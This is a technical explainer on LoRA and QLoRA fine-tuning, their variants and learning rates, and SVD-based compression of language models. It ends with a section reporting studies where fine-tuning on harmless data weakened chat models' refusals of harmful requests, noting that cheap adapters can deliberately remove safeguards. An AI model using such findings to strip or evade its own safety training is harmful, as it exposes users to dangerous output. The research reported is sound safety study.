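$$\frac{32}{64} = 0.5 \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{8}{64} + \frac{32}{64\cdot 256} \approx 0.127 \text{ bits per weight}$$

This saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-weight model. QLoRA also moves the optimiser's averages to the computer's main memory when a long input would otherwise use up the graphics processor's memory.

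When fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the 4-bit model took 5,048 MB of memory and the adapters took 26 MB. The gradients that training stores for the adapters' inputs took 567 MB, or 18 MB per sequence when the program recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them. Adding more adapters therefore adds little memory, and Dettmers and colleagues found that it helped. On LLaMA-7B, adapters on the query and value matrices alone fell short of full fine-tuning, while adapters on every linear layer matched it. The rank made little difference, as in the GPT-3 experiments.

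The QLoRA paper claims that QLoRA loses no performance compared with 16-bit full fine-tuning. But its main comparisons used models of up to 3 billion weights, so the claim is less certain at 65 billion. *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) also reports no degradation for 4-bit models in its own setting. QLoRA is still used for specialised work. For example, *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) uses it to adapt a language model to protein sequences.

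### Why LoRA divides by the rank

The factor 1/r makes the size of the first update independent of the rank. Thinking Machines explain this by splitting the adapter into r rank-1 terms, $BA = \sum_i b_i a_i^{\top}$, where $b_i$ is a column of B and $a_i^{\top}$ is the matching row of A. At the start of training, each $b_i$ is zero and each $a_i$ is a random vector drawn from the same distribution whatever the rank.

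Adam divides each gradient by an estimate of its size, so its first step moves every entry of B by about the learning rate η, up or down. The first change to the weight matrix is then roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top} = -\alpha\eta\cdot\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\mathrm{sign}(Ga_i)\,a_i^{\top}$$

The right-hand side contains an average of r random terms with the same expected value. Averaging more terms reduces the noise but doesn't change the expected value, so a rank-256 adapter should initially change the model about as much as a rank-1 adapter does. In Thinking Machines' experiments, the learning curves for different ranks were so close at the start that the researchers worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank. The curves separated later, but the best learning rate still changed by less than a factor of 2 between rank 4 and rank 512.

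Thinking Machines estimated that the best learning rate for LoRA is 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, based on 14 Llama and Qwen models. They suggest a ratio of about 15 for runs of fewer than roughly 100 steps. Short runs need a higher rate because B starts at zero, and while it is small, changes to A have almost no effect. Nobody has a good explanation for the factor of 10. By one calculation they tried, the ratio should equal the model's vector length divided by 2α, which is 64 for a length of 4,096 and their α of 32.

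This makes it easy to test LoRA unfairly. The *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep the learning rate they used for full fine-tuning and then conclude that LoRA works poorly.

### Variants and the tuned learning rate

Researchers have proposed dozens of LoRA variants, many with large reported gains. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked 64 such papers and found that 46 compared methods at a fixed learning rate. They tested nine variants against ordinary LoRA on models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights, tuning the learning rate for each method. At their best rates, the methods mostly finished within one or two percentage points of each other.

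*Scaling with rank (rsLoRA).* High-rank adapters can learn too slowly when the scaling factor shrinks as 1/r. Rank-stabilised LoRA divides by the square root instead:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}BA$$

The optimiser determines which scaling factor keeps the expected first update independent of rank. Under plain gradient descent, the step in B is proportional to the scaling factor, so the expected first update shrinks in proportion to 1/r with α/r and stays constant with α/√r. Under Adam, α/r keeps the update constant, while α/√r makes it grow with the square root of the rank.

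At any single rank, rsLoRA is LoRA with α multiplied by √r. It can therefore make settings easier to reuse across ranks, but it cannot outperform LoRA at a given rank if α and the learning rates are well tuned. Thinking Machines considered raising α at high ranks in this way, but could not improve on the standard settings in their experiments.

*Unequal learning rates (LoRA+).* A starts at its normal size and B at zero, but ordinary training uses the same learning rate for both. LoRA+ gives B a higher one:

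$$\eta_B = \lambda\,\eta_A, \qquad \lambda > 1$$

Thinking Machines show that with Adam, four settings (α, the initial size of A and the two learning rates) amount to only two independent choices. For example, doubling both the initial size of A and its learning rate while halving α leaves training unchanged. One choice sets how fast the model changes at the start, and the other sets how many steps A takes to move far from its random starting point. LoRA+ differs modestly from LoRA by making A change more slowly relative to B.

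*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) tested LoRA+ with λ = 16. LoRA+ beat LoRA at small learning rates, but the advantage faded as LoRA approached its best rate. In one sweep, LoRA's average score rose from 54.2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ to 90.8 at 5×10⁻⁴, so a variant can appear much better than LoRA if LoRA's learning rate is poorly chosen.

*Magnitude and direction (DoRA).* In LoRA, the same two factors have to adjust both the length of each column of the weight matrix and the direction in which it points. DoRA separates the two by training a length $m_j$ for each column j:

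$$w'_j = m_j\,\frac{w_j + \Delta w_j}{\|w_j + \Delta w_j\|}, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

At the start, $m_j$ is the column's original length, so DoRA also begins at the original model. Lee and colleagues cite a reported gain of 37.2% over LoRA on commonsense questions. In their own tuned tests on Gemma-3-1B, DoRA's advantage peaked at 1.1 points on mathematics and 0.95 on code, both at rank 8. On an instruction-following test, LoRA's best score was slightly higher, at 28.2 to DoRA's 27.4. DoRA may help a little at low ranks, but these results don't support the reported 37.2% gain.

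*Initialisation from the SVD (PiSSA).* Because B starts at zero, LoRA can be slow to get going. PiSSA starts the adapter with the r largest singular components of W and freezes what remains:

$$B_0A_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad W_{\mathrm{res}} = W - B_0A_0$$

The two parts add up to W, so the model's outputs are unchanged at the start. But both factors start out large, so a small step in either changes the outputs a lot. Lee and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss around the starting point, since sharper curvature calls for smaller steps. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA's curvature was about ten times LoRA's, and its best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's.

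A comparison at a single learning rate can therefore favour either method. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems for Gemma-3-1B at rank 128 and a batch size of 64. It includes MiLoRA, which starts from the r *smallest* components instead.

| Learning rate | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10⁻⁵ | 9.1 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 11.3 |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 17.5 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 19.6 |
| 6.3×10⁻⁴ | 20.5 | 20.8 | 19.1 | 19.6 |
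| 1.1×10⁻³ | 19.8 | 19.9 | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Best of all rates tested | 20.5 | 20.8 | 20.7 | 20.0 |

PiSSA scores about 50% higher than LoRA at the lowest of these learning rates, but LoRA leads by more than four points at the highest. When each method uses its best learning rate, they are practically tied, and it hardly matters whether the adapter starts from the largest components, the smallest components or random numbers. Rank has some effect, with PiSSA trailing LoRA by up to 1.7 points at ranks of 32 and below and leading by 0.3 points at rank 256.

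*Fewer numbers to train (LoRA-XS).* LoRA-XS also starts from the SVD of W, but it freezes the singular directions and trains only a small r×r matrix R between them:

$$W' = W + U_r\Sigma_r R V_r^{\top}$$

Here U_r, Σ_r and V_r hold the top r output directions, singular values and input directions of W. At rank 16, this method trains 256 numbers per matrix, while LoRA trains 131,072 for a 4096×4096 matrix. It is meant to make adapters smaller, so a fair test would measure how much accuracy it loses at its best learning rate. Lee and colleagues left out methods that train far fewer weights than LoRA, so their comparison does not measure this loss.

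In GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found little overlap between the directions an adapter had learned and the strongest directions of W. LoRA-XS can only recombine those strongest directions, so at a small rank it may miss the ones a task needs.

*Optimiser mismatch (LoFT).* Adam's running averages assume that each weight keeps the same meaning from step to step. In LoRA, the meaning of B changes whenever A does. If G_s is the gradient at step s and c_s is the weight that Adam's average gives it, then the average for B at step t is, apart from the factor α/r, the left-hand side below:

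$$\sum_{s\le t} c_s\,G_s A_s^{\top} \quad\neq\quad \Big(\sum_{s\le t} c_s\,G_s\Big)A_t^{\top}$$

The right-hand side is the average that full fine-tuning would keep, mapped through the current A. The two sides are equal only if A has not changed. In *LoFT*, Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues (2026) correct this mismatch by projecting both of Adam's averages into the adapter's current subspace, which also removes the need to choose α. They report that LoFT consistently beats LoRA-style methods and comes much closer to full fine-tuning.

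LoFT's advantage over LoRA mostly disappeared when Lee and colleagues tested it with tuned learning rates. All ten methods they compared, including LoFT, scored within 0.84 points of each other on mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, and all scored about 37% on commonsense questions with Gemma-3-1B. These models are small, and on larger ones Lee and colleagues tested only PiSSA, MiLoRA, DoRA and a variant that starts both factors at random. LoFT could still help at larger sizes, but its published gains need to be replicated against a tuned baseline.

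Ordinary LoRA with a well-chosen learning rate is therefore a sensible default for most purposes. Lee and colleagues note an exception, LoRA-One, whose paper reports a gain of about 2% even after a full search over learning rates. There are also reasons besides accuracy to choose a variant, since some aim to reduce forgetting and others to preserve the model's refusal of harmful requests.

### When training finds a low-rank solution

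Training might not find a good low-rank change even if one exists. LoRA multiplies two trained matrices together, so training can get stuck at poor solutions where full fine-tuning would not. Earlier theoretical work mostly avoided this problem by assuming the model changes so little that its outputs are almost linear in the weights, or by studying highly simplified set-ups.

Kim, Kim and Ryu, in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025), drop those assumptions. They prove that, in what they call the generic regime, training converges either to a global minimum (the lowest loss available), where the adapter has low rank and small weights, or to a solution with high rank and large weights. The full title describes the second outcome as one where LoRA "fails loudly", because the adapter would look very different from one produced by a successful run.

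They then argue that two standard choices steer training towards the good solution. Starting B at zero puts the adapter in the region of small weights from the beginning. Weight decay, which shrinks every trained weight slightly at each step, helps to keep it there. Weight decay also favours low rank, because of a standard identity for the smallest pair of factors that gives a particular product M:

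$$\min_{BA=M}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2\right) = \sum_i \sigma_i(M)$$

Penalising the squared size of A and B has the same effect as penalising the sum of the singular values of their product. This tends to push small singular values to exactly zero, which lowers the product's rank.

The result helps explain why LoRA usually trains without trouble. It concerns the training loss, so it does not guarantee good answers on new inputs. The lowest loss an adapter can reach may also be higher than the lowest loss full fine-tuning can reach.

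The argument about starting points also applies less well to PiSSA, whose adapter begins with the largest components of W. If weight decay shrinks an ordinary LoRA adapter to zero, the layer returns to its original weights, but with PiSSA the layer loses those components.

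## SVD compression of language models from 2022: weighting and whitening

Plain truncation, the simplest form of SVD compression, fails almost completely on large language models. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used it in *SVD-LLM* to remove 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters, the model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 5.68 to 20,061. Guessing uniformly at random from the model's 32,000-token vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000.

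Between 2022 and 2024, three methods (FWSVD, ASVD and SVD-LLM) changed which components truncation discards. SVD-LLM kept LLaMA-7B's perplexity below 8 at the same level of compression, without retraining.

### Why plain truncation fails

The singular values of language models' weight matrices fall slowly. Hsu and colleagues divided the components of a BERT model into tenths by size, and the average singular value was 2.67 in the largest tenth, 1.18 in the fifth-largest and 0.35 in the smallest. With these singular values, removing a fifth of the weights from a square matrix would mean discarding three-fifths of its components, the largest of which would be nearly half as large as the top ones.

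Large activations can amplify the weight errors that truncation causes. Yuan, Shang and colleagues (2023) point out in *ASVD* that a few entries in a language model's activation vectors are far larger than the rest. If an input entry is 100, an error of 0.01 in a weight that multiplies it changes the output by 1. When they removed 5% of LLaMA-7B's parameters by plain truncation, perplexity rose to 2,800.

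A small example shows how truncation can pick the wrong component. Suppose a layer receives two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 3), which form the columns of X:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WX = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Plain truncation to rank 1 keeps the weight 3 and drops the weight 2, which removes the 6 from the output and gives a squared error of 36. Dropping the weight 3 instead would give a squared error of 9.

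Plain truncation harms larger models much less. When Wang and colleagues removed 20% of the parameters this way, perplexity was 946 for LLaMA-13B, 54 for LLaMA-30B and 11.3 for LLaMA-65B. SVD-LLM still did much better on the 65B model, with a perplexity of 6.58.

### Three choices of scaling matrix

All three methods multiply W by an invertible matrix S, truncate the product, and then undo the multiplication:

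$$W' = (WS)_r\,S^{-1}$$

The subscript r means truncation to rank r. The inverse merges into the right-hand factor, so the compressed layer takes no more space than it would under plain truncation. The methods differ in S:

| Method | Scaling matrix S | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain truncation | identity | none |
| FWSVD | diagonal, from the gradients of a task's loss | training data for the task |
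| ASVD | diagonal, from the average size of each input entry | a small text sample |
| SVD-LLM | full matrix with SSᵀ = XXᵀ | a small text sample |

### FWSVD: weighting by effect on the loss

Hsu and colleagues wanted truncation to preserve the weights that matter most to a task. They measured a weight's importance by its Fisher information, which they estimated as the average squared gradient of the loss over the training examples:

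$$\hat I_{ij} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\left(\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial W_{ij}}\right)^2$$

If a weight has large gradients, a small error in it changes the loss a lot. Ideally, one would multiply the squared error in each weight by its own importance and minimise the total, but that problem generally has no closed-form solution. Hsu and colleagues therefore gave the same importance to all the weights that multiply a given input entry. These weights form a row of the matrix in their notation and a column in the notation used here, where S becomes

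$$S_{jj} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \hat I_{ij}}$$

FWSVD corrected the odd result from the experiment that removed different tenths of BERT's components. Removing the smallest tenth cut performance by 4.9% under plain SVD but by only 0.2% under FWSVD. FWSVD nevertheless gave a larger error in the weights than plain SVD for most groups of components.

They then kept a third of the components in BERT's transformer layers, which removed 39% of the model's parameters. The table gives the compressed model's average score on seven language-understanding tasks. The original model averaged 84.1.

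| Method | Straight after truncation | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SVD | 42.9 | 80.1 |
| FWSVD | 59.4 | 82.2 |

Fine-tuning reduced FWSVD's lead from 16.5 points to 2.1. The choice of components therefore matters most when retraining the model is impractical, as it usually is for large language models.

FWSVD needs a task with a loss and training data, so it suits a model built for one task better than a general one. Its importance scores would protect a chat model's refusals only if the training data included refusals. *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model* (2022) criticises the shared importance score as "a strong assumption", and reports more accurate solutions when each weight has its own score.

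Computing gradients also takes a lot of memory. In Wang and colleagues' tests, FWSVD ran out of memory on LLaMA-13B and larger models. On LLaMA-7B with 20% of the parameters removed, it reached a perplexity of 1,727, which is better than plain truncation but still too high for the model to be useful.

### ASVD: scaling by the size of the activations

ASVD replaces gradients with a simpler measurement. Yuan and colleagues ran 32 passages of 2,048 tokens from WikiText through the model and recorded the average absolute size of each input entry. They used this calibration data to set

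$$S_{jj} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|X_{jt}|\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

where t runs over the n calibration tokens. Columns of W that multiply large inputs become larger in WS, so truncation tends to preserve them.

The table gives their results for LLaMA-2-7B. Penn Treebank is a collection of newspaper text, and MMLU is a set of four-option exam questions, so guessing scores 25%. Yuan and colleagues report the share of parameters kept, but the table shows the share removed.

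| Parameters removed | WikiText-2 perplexity | Penn Treebank perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | 20.8 | 34.9% |
| 5% | 5.64 | 24.0 | 33.2% |
| 10% | 5.93 | 32.6 | 32.6% |
| 15% | 6.74 | 59.8 | 31.6% |
| 20% | 8.91 | 114.7 | 28.2% |
| 25% | 18.97 | 432.6 | 26.0% |

ASVD works well until about 10% of the parameters are removed. At 20%, the model's margin over random guessing on MMLU has shrunk by about two-thirds. Perplexity also worsens much earlier on Penn Treebank than on WikiText-2, which resembles the calibration text. With 15% of the parameters removed, it rises by 23% on WikiText-2 but almost triples on Penn Treebank.

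ASVD also gives different layers different ranks, but this explains only part of its advantage over plain truncation. When both methods used the same rank search and removed 5% of the parameters, perplexity was 46.8 with plain truncation and 5.64 with ASVD.

Factorising the key and value matrices can also reduce the memory a model needs while generating text. The model stores the key and value vectors of every earlier token in the KV cache, which can become large on long inputs. If a factorised matrix has rank r, the model can store the r intermediate numbers instead of the full vector. Yuan and colleagues halved LLaMA-2-7B's cache this way, and perplexity rose only from 5.47 to 5.67.

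ASVD ignores correlations between input entries because its diagonal S treats each entry separately. For example, the matrix from the hand-worked SVD has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). If its inputs are (5, −5) and (1, 1), both entries have an average absolute value of 3, so S is a multiple of the identity and ASVD discards the same component as plain truncation. The output for (5, −5) becomes (0, 0) instead of (15, −5), which gives a total squared error of 250 over the two inputs. Discarding the other component would have given a total of 90.

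### SVD-LLM: whitening

SVD-LLM chooses S so that truncation minimises the error in the layer's output on the calibration data. Let E = W − W' be the error in the weights. The squared error in the output is then

$$\|EX\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(E\,XX^{\top}E^{\top}) = \mathrm{tr}(E\,SS^{\top}E^{\top}) = \|ES\|_F^2 = \|WS - W'S\|_F^2$$

The second step uses SSᵀ = XXᵀ. Wang and colleagues obtain such an S from the Cholesky decomposition, which factorises XXᵀ into a triangular matrix and its transpose.

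The best W' of rank r is therefore the one that brings W'S as close as possible to WS. Since S is invertible, W'S can be any matrix of rank r, and the Eckart–Young theorem says that the closest one is the truncation of WS. Multiplying by the inverse of S recovers the weights:

$$W' = (WS)_r\,S^{-1}, \qquad \|WX - W'X\|_F^2 = \sum_{i>r}\sigma_i(WS)^2$$

In the example with W = diag(3, 2), XXᵀ is diag(1, 9), so S = diag(1, 3) and WS = diag(3, 6). Truncation now keeps the 6. Multiplying by the inverse of S gives W' = diag(0, 2), and the squared output error is 9 instead of 36.

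Whitening also works for the correlated inputs on which ASVD failed. For the inputs (5, −5) and (1, 1), WS has singular values of √250 and √90. Truncation discards the smaller one, which gives the lower error of 90.

The name comes from the effect on the inputs. The transformed inputs S⁻¹X satisfy

$$(S^{-1}X)(S^{-1}X)^{\top} = I$$

so they are uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction, like white noise. Plain truncation minimises the output error for exactly this kind of input, as Denton and colleagues had noted in 2014.

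The derivation requires XXᵀ to be invertible, and it isn't if some input direction never occurs in the calibration text. *Zero Sum SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by first adding a small multiple of the identity to XXᵀ.

According to *SVD-Surgeon* (Safari and Hutter, 2026), DRONE, a 2021 method for language models, already minimised the output error instead of the weight error. Whitening guarantees the best result only for one layer at a time and only on the calibration inputs, and it does not minimise the loss of the whole model.

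### Results on LLaMA-7B

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA-7B, using 256 samples from WikiText-2 as calibration data. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 and average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests of common sense, science and mathematics. The test prompts contain no worked examples (zero-shot).

| Parameters removed | Plain SVD | FWSVD | ASVD | SVD-LLM | ASVD accuracy | SVD-LLM accuracy |
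|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.68 | 5.68 | 5.68 | 5.68 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 20,061 | 1,727 | 11.1 | 7.94 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 13,103 | 20,127 | 51 | 9.56 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 52,489 | 18,156 | 1,407 | 13.1 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 131,715 | 24,391 | 15,358 | 24.0 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 105,474 | 32,194 | 57,057 | 42.3 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

At high compression, SVD-LLM has far lower perplexity than the other methods, but its accuracy is less impressive. Models that have broken down completely still score about 0.30 on these tests, mostly by chance. SVD-LLM loses about a third of the original model's accuracy above 0.30 at 20% compression, and about two-thirds at 40%. The 40% rise in perplexity at 20% compression is little indication of so large a loss.

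At 40% and above, these results also include a second step. Compressing the early layers slightly changes the inputs to later layers, so the program recalculates one factor of each matrix to fit the new inputs. At 60%, this lowered perplexity from 66.6 to 42.3. At 20%, it made the results slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues left it out.

At light compression, the comparison with ASVD depends on who ran it. Yuan and colleagues later tested both methods on LLaMA-2-7B and added a version of ASVD that combines whitening with their search for ranks:

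| Parameters removed | SVD-LLM | ASVD | ASVD with whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.27 | 5.93 | 5.74 |
| 20% | 8.38 | 8.91 | 6.86 |
| 30% | 10.67 | 159.2 | 10.62 |
| 40% | 16.14 | 730.6 | 19.12 |

ASVD beats SVD-LLM at 10% compression because it barely compresses the most sensitive layers, while SVD-LLM compresses every matrix by the same proportion. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ASVD took 5.5 hours to compress LLaMA-7B, most of it spent on the rank search, while SVD-LLM took 15 minutes.

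The two ideas work well together up to about 30% compression, and several later methods combine them. For example, *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) gives each matrix its own compression ratio. *Dobi-SVD* (2025) learns where to truncate each layer and reports a perplexity of 9.07 on LLaMA-7B at 40% compression by its own measure.

SVD-LLM made LLaMA-7B generate text up to 1.2 times as fast on a graphics processor when it removed 20% of the parameters, and up to 1.7 times as fast when it removed 40%. Quantisation was much better for saving memory alone. Storing LLaMA-7B's weights in 4 bits reduced them to 3.9 GB with a perplexity of 6.21, which is lower than SVD-LLM achieved when it removed 20% of the parameters.

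Combining SVD compression with quantisation helps when a 4-bit model is still too large. SVD-LLM with 4-bit quantisation gave a 2.1 GB model with a perplexity of 13.3, while a 3-bit model took 2.8 GB and had a perplexity of 16.3.

### Repairing a truncated model with LoRA

An optional last step fine-tunes the truncated model to recover some of what it lost. If truncation has left the factors $W_u$ and $W_v$, Wang and colleagues add a LoRA adapter to each:

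$$W' = (W_u + B_uA_u)(W_v + B_vA_v)$$

After training, each adapter merges into its factor, so the repaired model is no larger than the truncated one. The table gives LLaMA-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 before and after the repair.

| Parameters removed | ASVD | ASVD + LoRA | SVD-LLM | SVD-LLM + LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.1 | 8.37 | 7.94 | 7.78 |
| 40% | 1,407 | 14.9 | 13.1 | 10.7 |
| 60% | 57,057 | 44.8 | 42.3 | 17.9 |
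| 80% | 43,406 | 271 | 819 | 33.2 |

The repair adds little to SVD-LLM at 20% compression but becomes essential at higher compression. It also rescues models that truncation has ruined. At 40%, it lowers ASVD's perplexity from 1,407 to 14.9, close to that of SVD-LLM without the repair.

As with Denton and colleagues' image networks, results after fine-tuning are poor evidence of how much survived the truncation. For a chat model, fine-tuning also makes safety tests harder to interpret, because either the truncation or the fine-tuning could have changed how often the model refuses.

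### MoDeGPT: factorising matrices in pairs

Factorising a square matrix saves space only if truncation discards more than half of its components. *MoDeGPT* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limitation by compressing matrices in pairs.

MoDeGPT compresses the value and output matrices of each attention head together. In LLaMA-2-7B, a head's value matrix reduces a vector of 4,096 numbers to 128, and its output matrix expands the result back to 4,096. Between these two steps, attention only takes weighted averages across tokens, so only the product of the two matrices matters. MoDeGPT whitens this product, truncates it to a rank k below 128, and uses the two factors as the new value and output matrices. Because two smaller matrices replace two larger ones, every discarded component saves space. Reducing k to 96 removes a quarter of the weights in these two matrices.

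This approach doesn't work for the other pairs because they have nonlinear steps between or around them. For the query and key matrices, MoDeGPT keeps only some of the matching entries in each head. In the MLP, it keeps some of the widened entries and adjusts the down-projection to compensate for the missing ones. Both procedures are closer to pruning than to SVD, and the matrices they compress hold about 83% of the weights in the layers. MoDeGPT's results are therefore only partly evidence about low-rank factorisation.

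MoDeGPT, calibrated on 128 samples from WikiText-2, raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity from 5.12 to 6.16 when it removed 20% of the parameters, to 7.51 at 30% and to 11.9 at 50%. At 30%, average accuracy on five zero-shot tests fell from 69.0% to 60.8%. It fell to 53.5% when every layer had the same compression ratio.

Lin and colleagues say that MoDeGPT retains 90–95% of zero-shot performance with 25–30% of the parameters removed. Their best LLaMA-2-7B model with 30% removed scored 62.0% on five tests, 90% of the original model's score. Guessing would score about 35% on these tests, so the compressed model kept only about 79% of the original's margin over guessing.

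Odema, De Micheli and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs*, reran both methods on newer models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the same five tests.

| Compression | Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 68.9 | 74.0 | 71.9 |
| 15% | SVD-LLM | 57.0 | 57.8 | 63.1 |
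| 15% | MoDeGPT | 65.7 | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| 30% | SVD-LLM | 49.1 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| 30% | MoDeGPT | 58.7 | 58.2 | 55.1 |
| 40% | SVD-LLM | 43.3 | 39.3 | 43.0 |
| 40% | MoDeGPT | 53.4 | 50.9 | 47.0 |

MoDeGPT scores highest in every comparison, although its lead on Qwen3-8B at 30% compression is only one point. Results on older models don't transfer reliably to newer ones. Before compression, Llama-3.1-8B scores five points higher than Llama-2-7B, but after SVD-LLM compresses both by 30%, it scores five points lower. At 40% compression, Llama-3.1-8B scores only about four points above guessing.

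### The choice of calibration data

Whitening and MoDeGPT both depend on the calibration text, because XXᵀ is a sum over its tokens. If an input direction is rare in that text, discarding it adds little to the error measured there, even if the direction is common when people use the model.

Whitening can be worse than plain truncation, which ignores the inputs, when the calibration data is unrepresentative. In the example with W = diag(3, 2), whitening on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 3) gave W' = diag(0, 2). If the inputs in actual use are (3, 0) and (0, 1), W' loses an output of 9, for a squared error of 81, while plain truncation would have lost an output of 2, for a squared error of 4.

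Real text collections differ much less than this. Wang and colleagues compressed LLaMA-7B by 20% with calibration data from WikiText-2 and then with data from C4, a large collection of web pages. The table gives perplexity on three kinds of text.

| Calibration data | WikiText-2 | Penn Treebank | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed model | 5.68 | 8.35 | 7.34 |
| WikiText-2 | 7.94 | 16.2 | 15.8 |
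| C4 | 8.62 | 14.6 | 13.8 |

They conclude that SVD-LLM is not very sensitive to the choice of calibration data, since no score changed by more than 13%. That is fair for these three collections, but compression nearly doubles perplexity on C4 even when the calibration data comes from C4, whereas perplexity on WikiText-2 rises by 40% or 52%. WikiText-2 perplexity, the main measure in most of these papers, therefore understates how much compression worsens predictions on other text.

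The best calibration data also depends on what the model is for. When Lin and colleagues removed 30% of LLaMA-2-70B's parameters, they compared calibration on WikiText-2 with calibration on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. Alpaca gave a worse perplexity on WikiText-2 (5.73 against 4.89) but a better average on 11 tasks (66.8% against 65.5%). On LLaMA-2-7B, zero-shot accuracy improved little beyond 128 calibration samples.

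Encyclopaedia articles are an odd choice of calibration data for a chat model because they contain almost no instructions or harmful requests. If a model recognises harmful requests by directions that are weak in ordinary prose, whitening on WikiText-2 would assign little error to removing those directions, and WikiText-2 perplexity would probably not reveal the loss.

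## How fine-tuning with adapters weakens refusals: findings from 2023

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed this for two models. Tests on newer models have often found the same effect, but how much refusals weaken ranges from not at all to severely. It is hard to tell whether LoRA's low rank affects this.

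### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. They gathered 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for full compliance. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, so it excludes partial compliance.

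To check GPT-4's scoring, the researchers scored 400 answers by hand. When they reduced the scores to harmful or not harmful, they largely agreed with GPT-4, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

The training data came from three public collections. Alpaca contains about 50,000 everyday instructions with answers, Dolly contains about 15,000, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions and answers about images. Each model was trained for one pass over the data. The table gives the harmfulness rates.

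| Training data | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% | – | – |

These Llama-2 runs changed every weight in the model. The GPT-3.5 results aren't evidence for or against LoRA, because OpenAI's service let customers choose only the number of passes through the data. In separate runs, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca with three parameter-efficient methods. The harmfulness rates were 25.2% with LoRA, 26.4% with LLaMA-Adapter and 24.8% with prefix tuning. Freezing the original weights therefore did not prevent fine-tuning from weakening refusals.

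Qi and colleagues removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly to imitate a developer who takes no precautions, so the full datasets might do less damage. The models were consistently more vulnerable in malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than in the other categories, so an average can hide a large loss in one area.

Researchers suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may work against it. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) offers some support for the second idea. It found that the gradients from harmless maths and code data mostly oppose those that would improve safety. The format of the data may matter too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points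 or mathematical formats tended to do the most harm. It also cites evidence that people can use cheap adapters to deliberately remove a chat model's safeguards.

### Mixed results on newer models

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the later studies, collected the settings of nearly 50,000 adapters from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that about 96% used LoRA. The researchers then fine-tuned four chat models on two popular conversational datasets, producing 235 variants. They compared LoRA with IA3, which trains vectors that rescale a model's activations, and with two methods that train vectors added to the prompt.

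LoRA and IA3 were generally safer than the prompt-based methods, but safety also depended heavily on the model. Llama-3-8B was fairly stable, Qwen2.5-7B became slightly safer, Gemma-7B lost the most safety, and Mistral-7B varied the most. Mistral-7B's developers released it without safety-specific training, so it is a poor test of whether trained refusals survive. Another 96 models, fine-tuned on code, were less safe overall than the originals and did not differ significantly in safety from the models fine-tuned on conversation.

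Taraghi and colleagues also tested fairness, using questions designed to reveal social bias. Models that became safer did not reliably become fairer. The study shows that LoRA is safer than some other parameter-efficient methods, but it included no fully fine-tuned models, so it does not show whether LoRA is safer than full fine-tuning.

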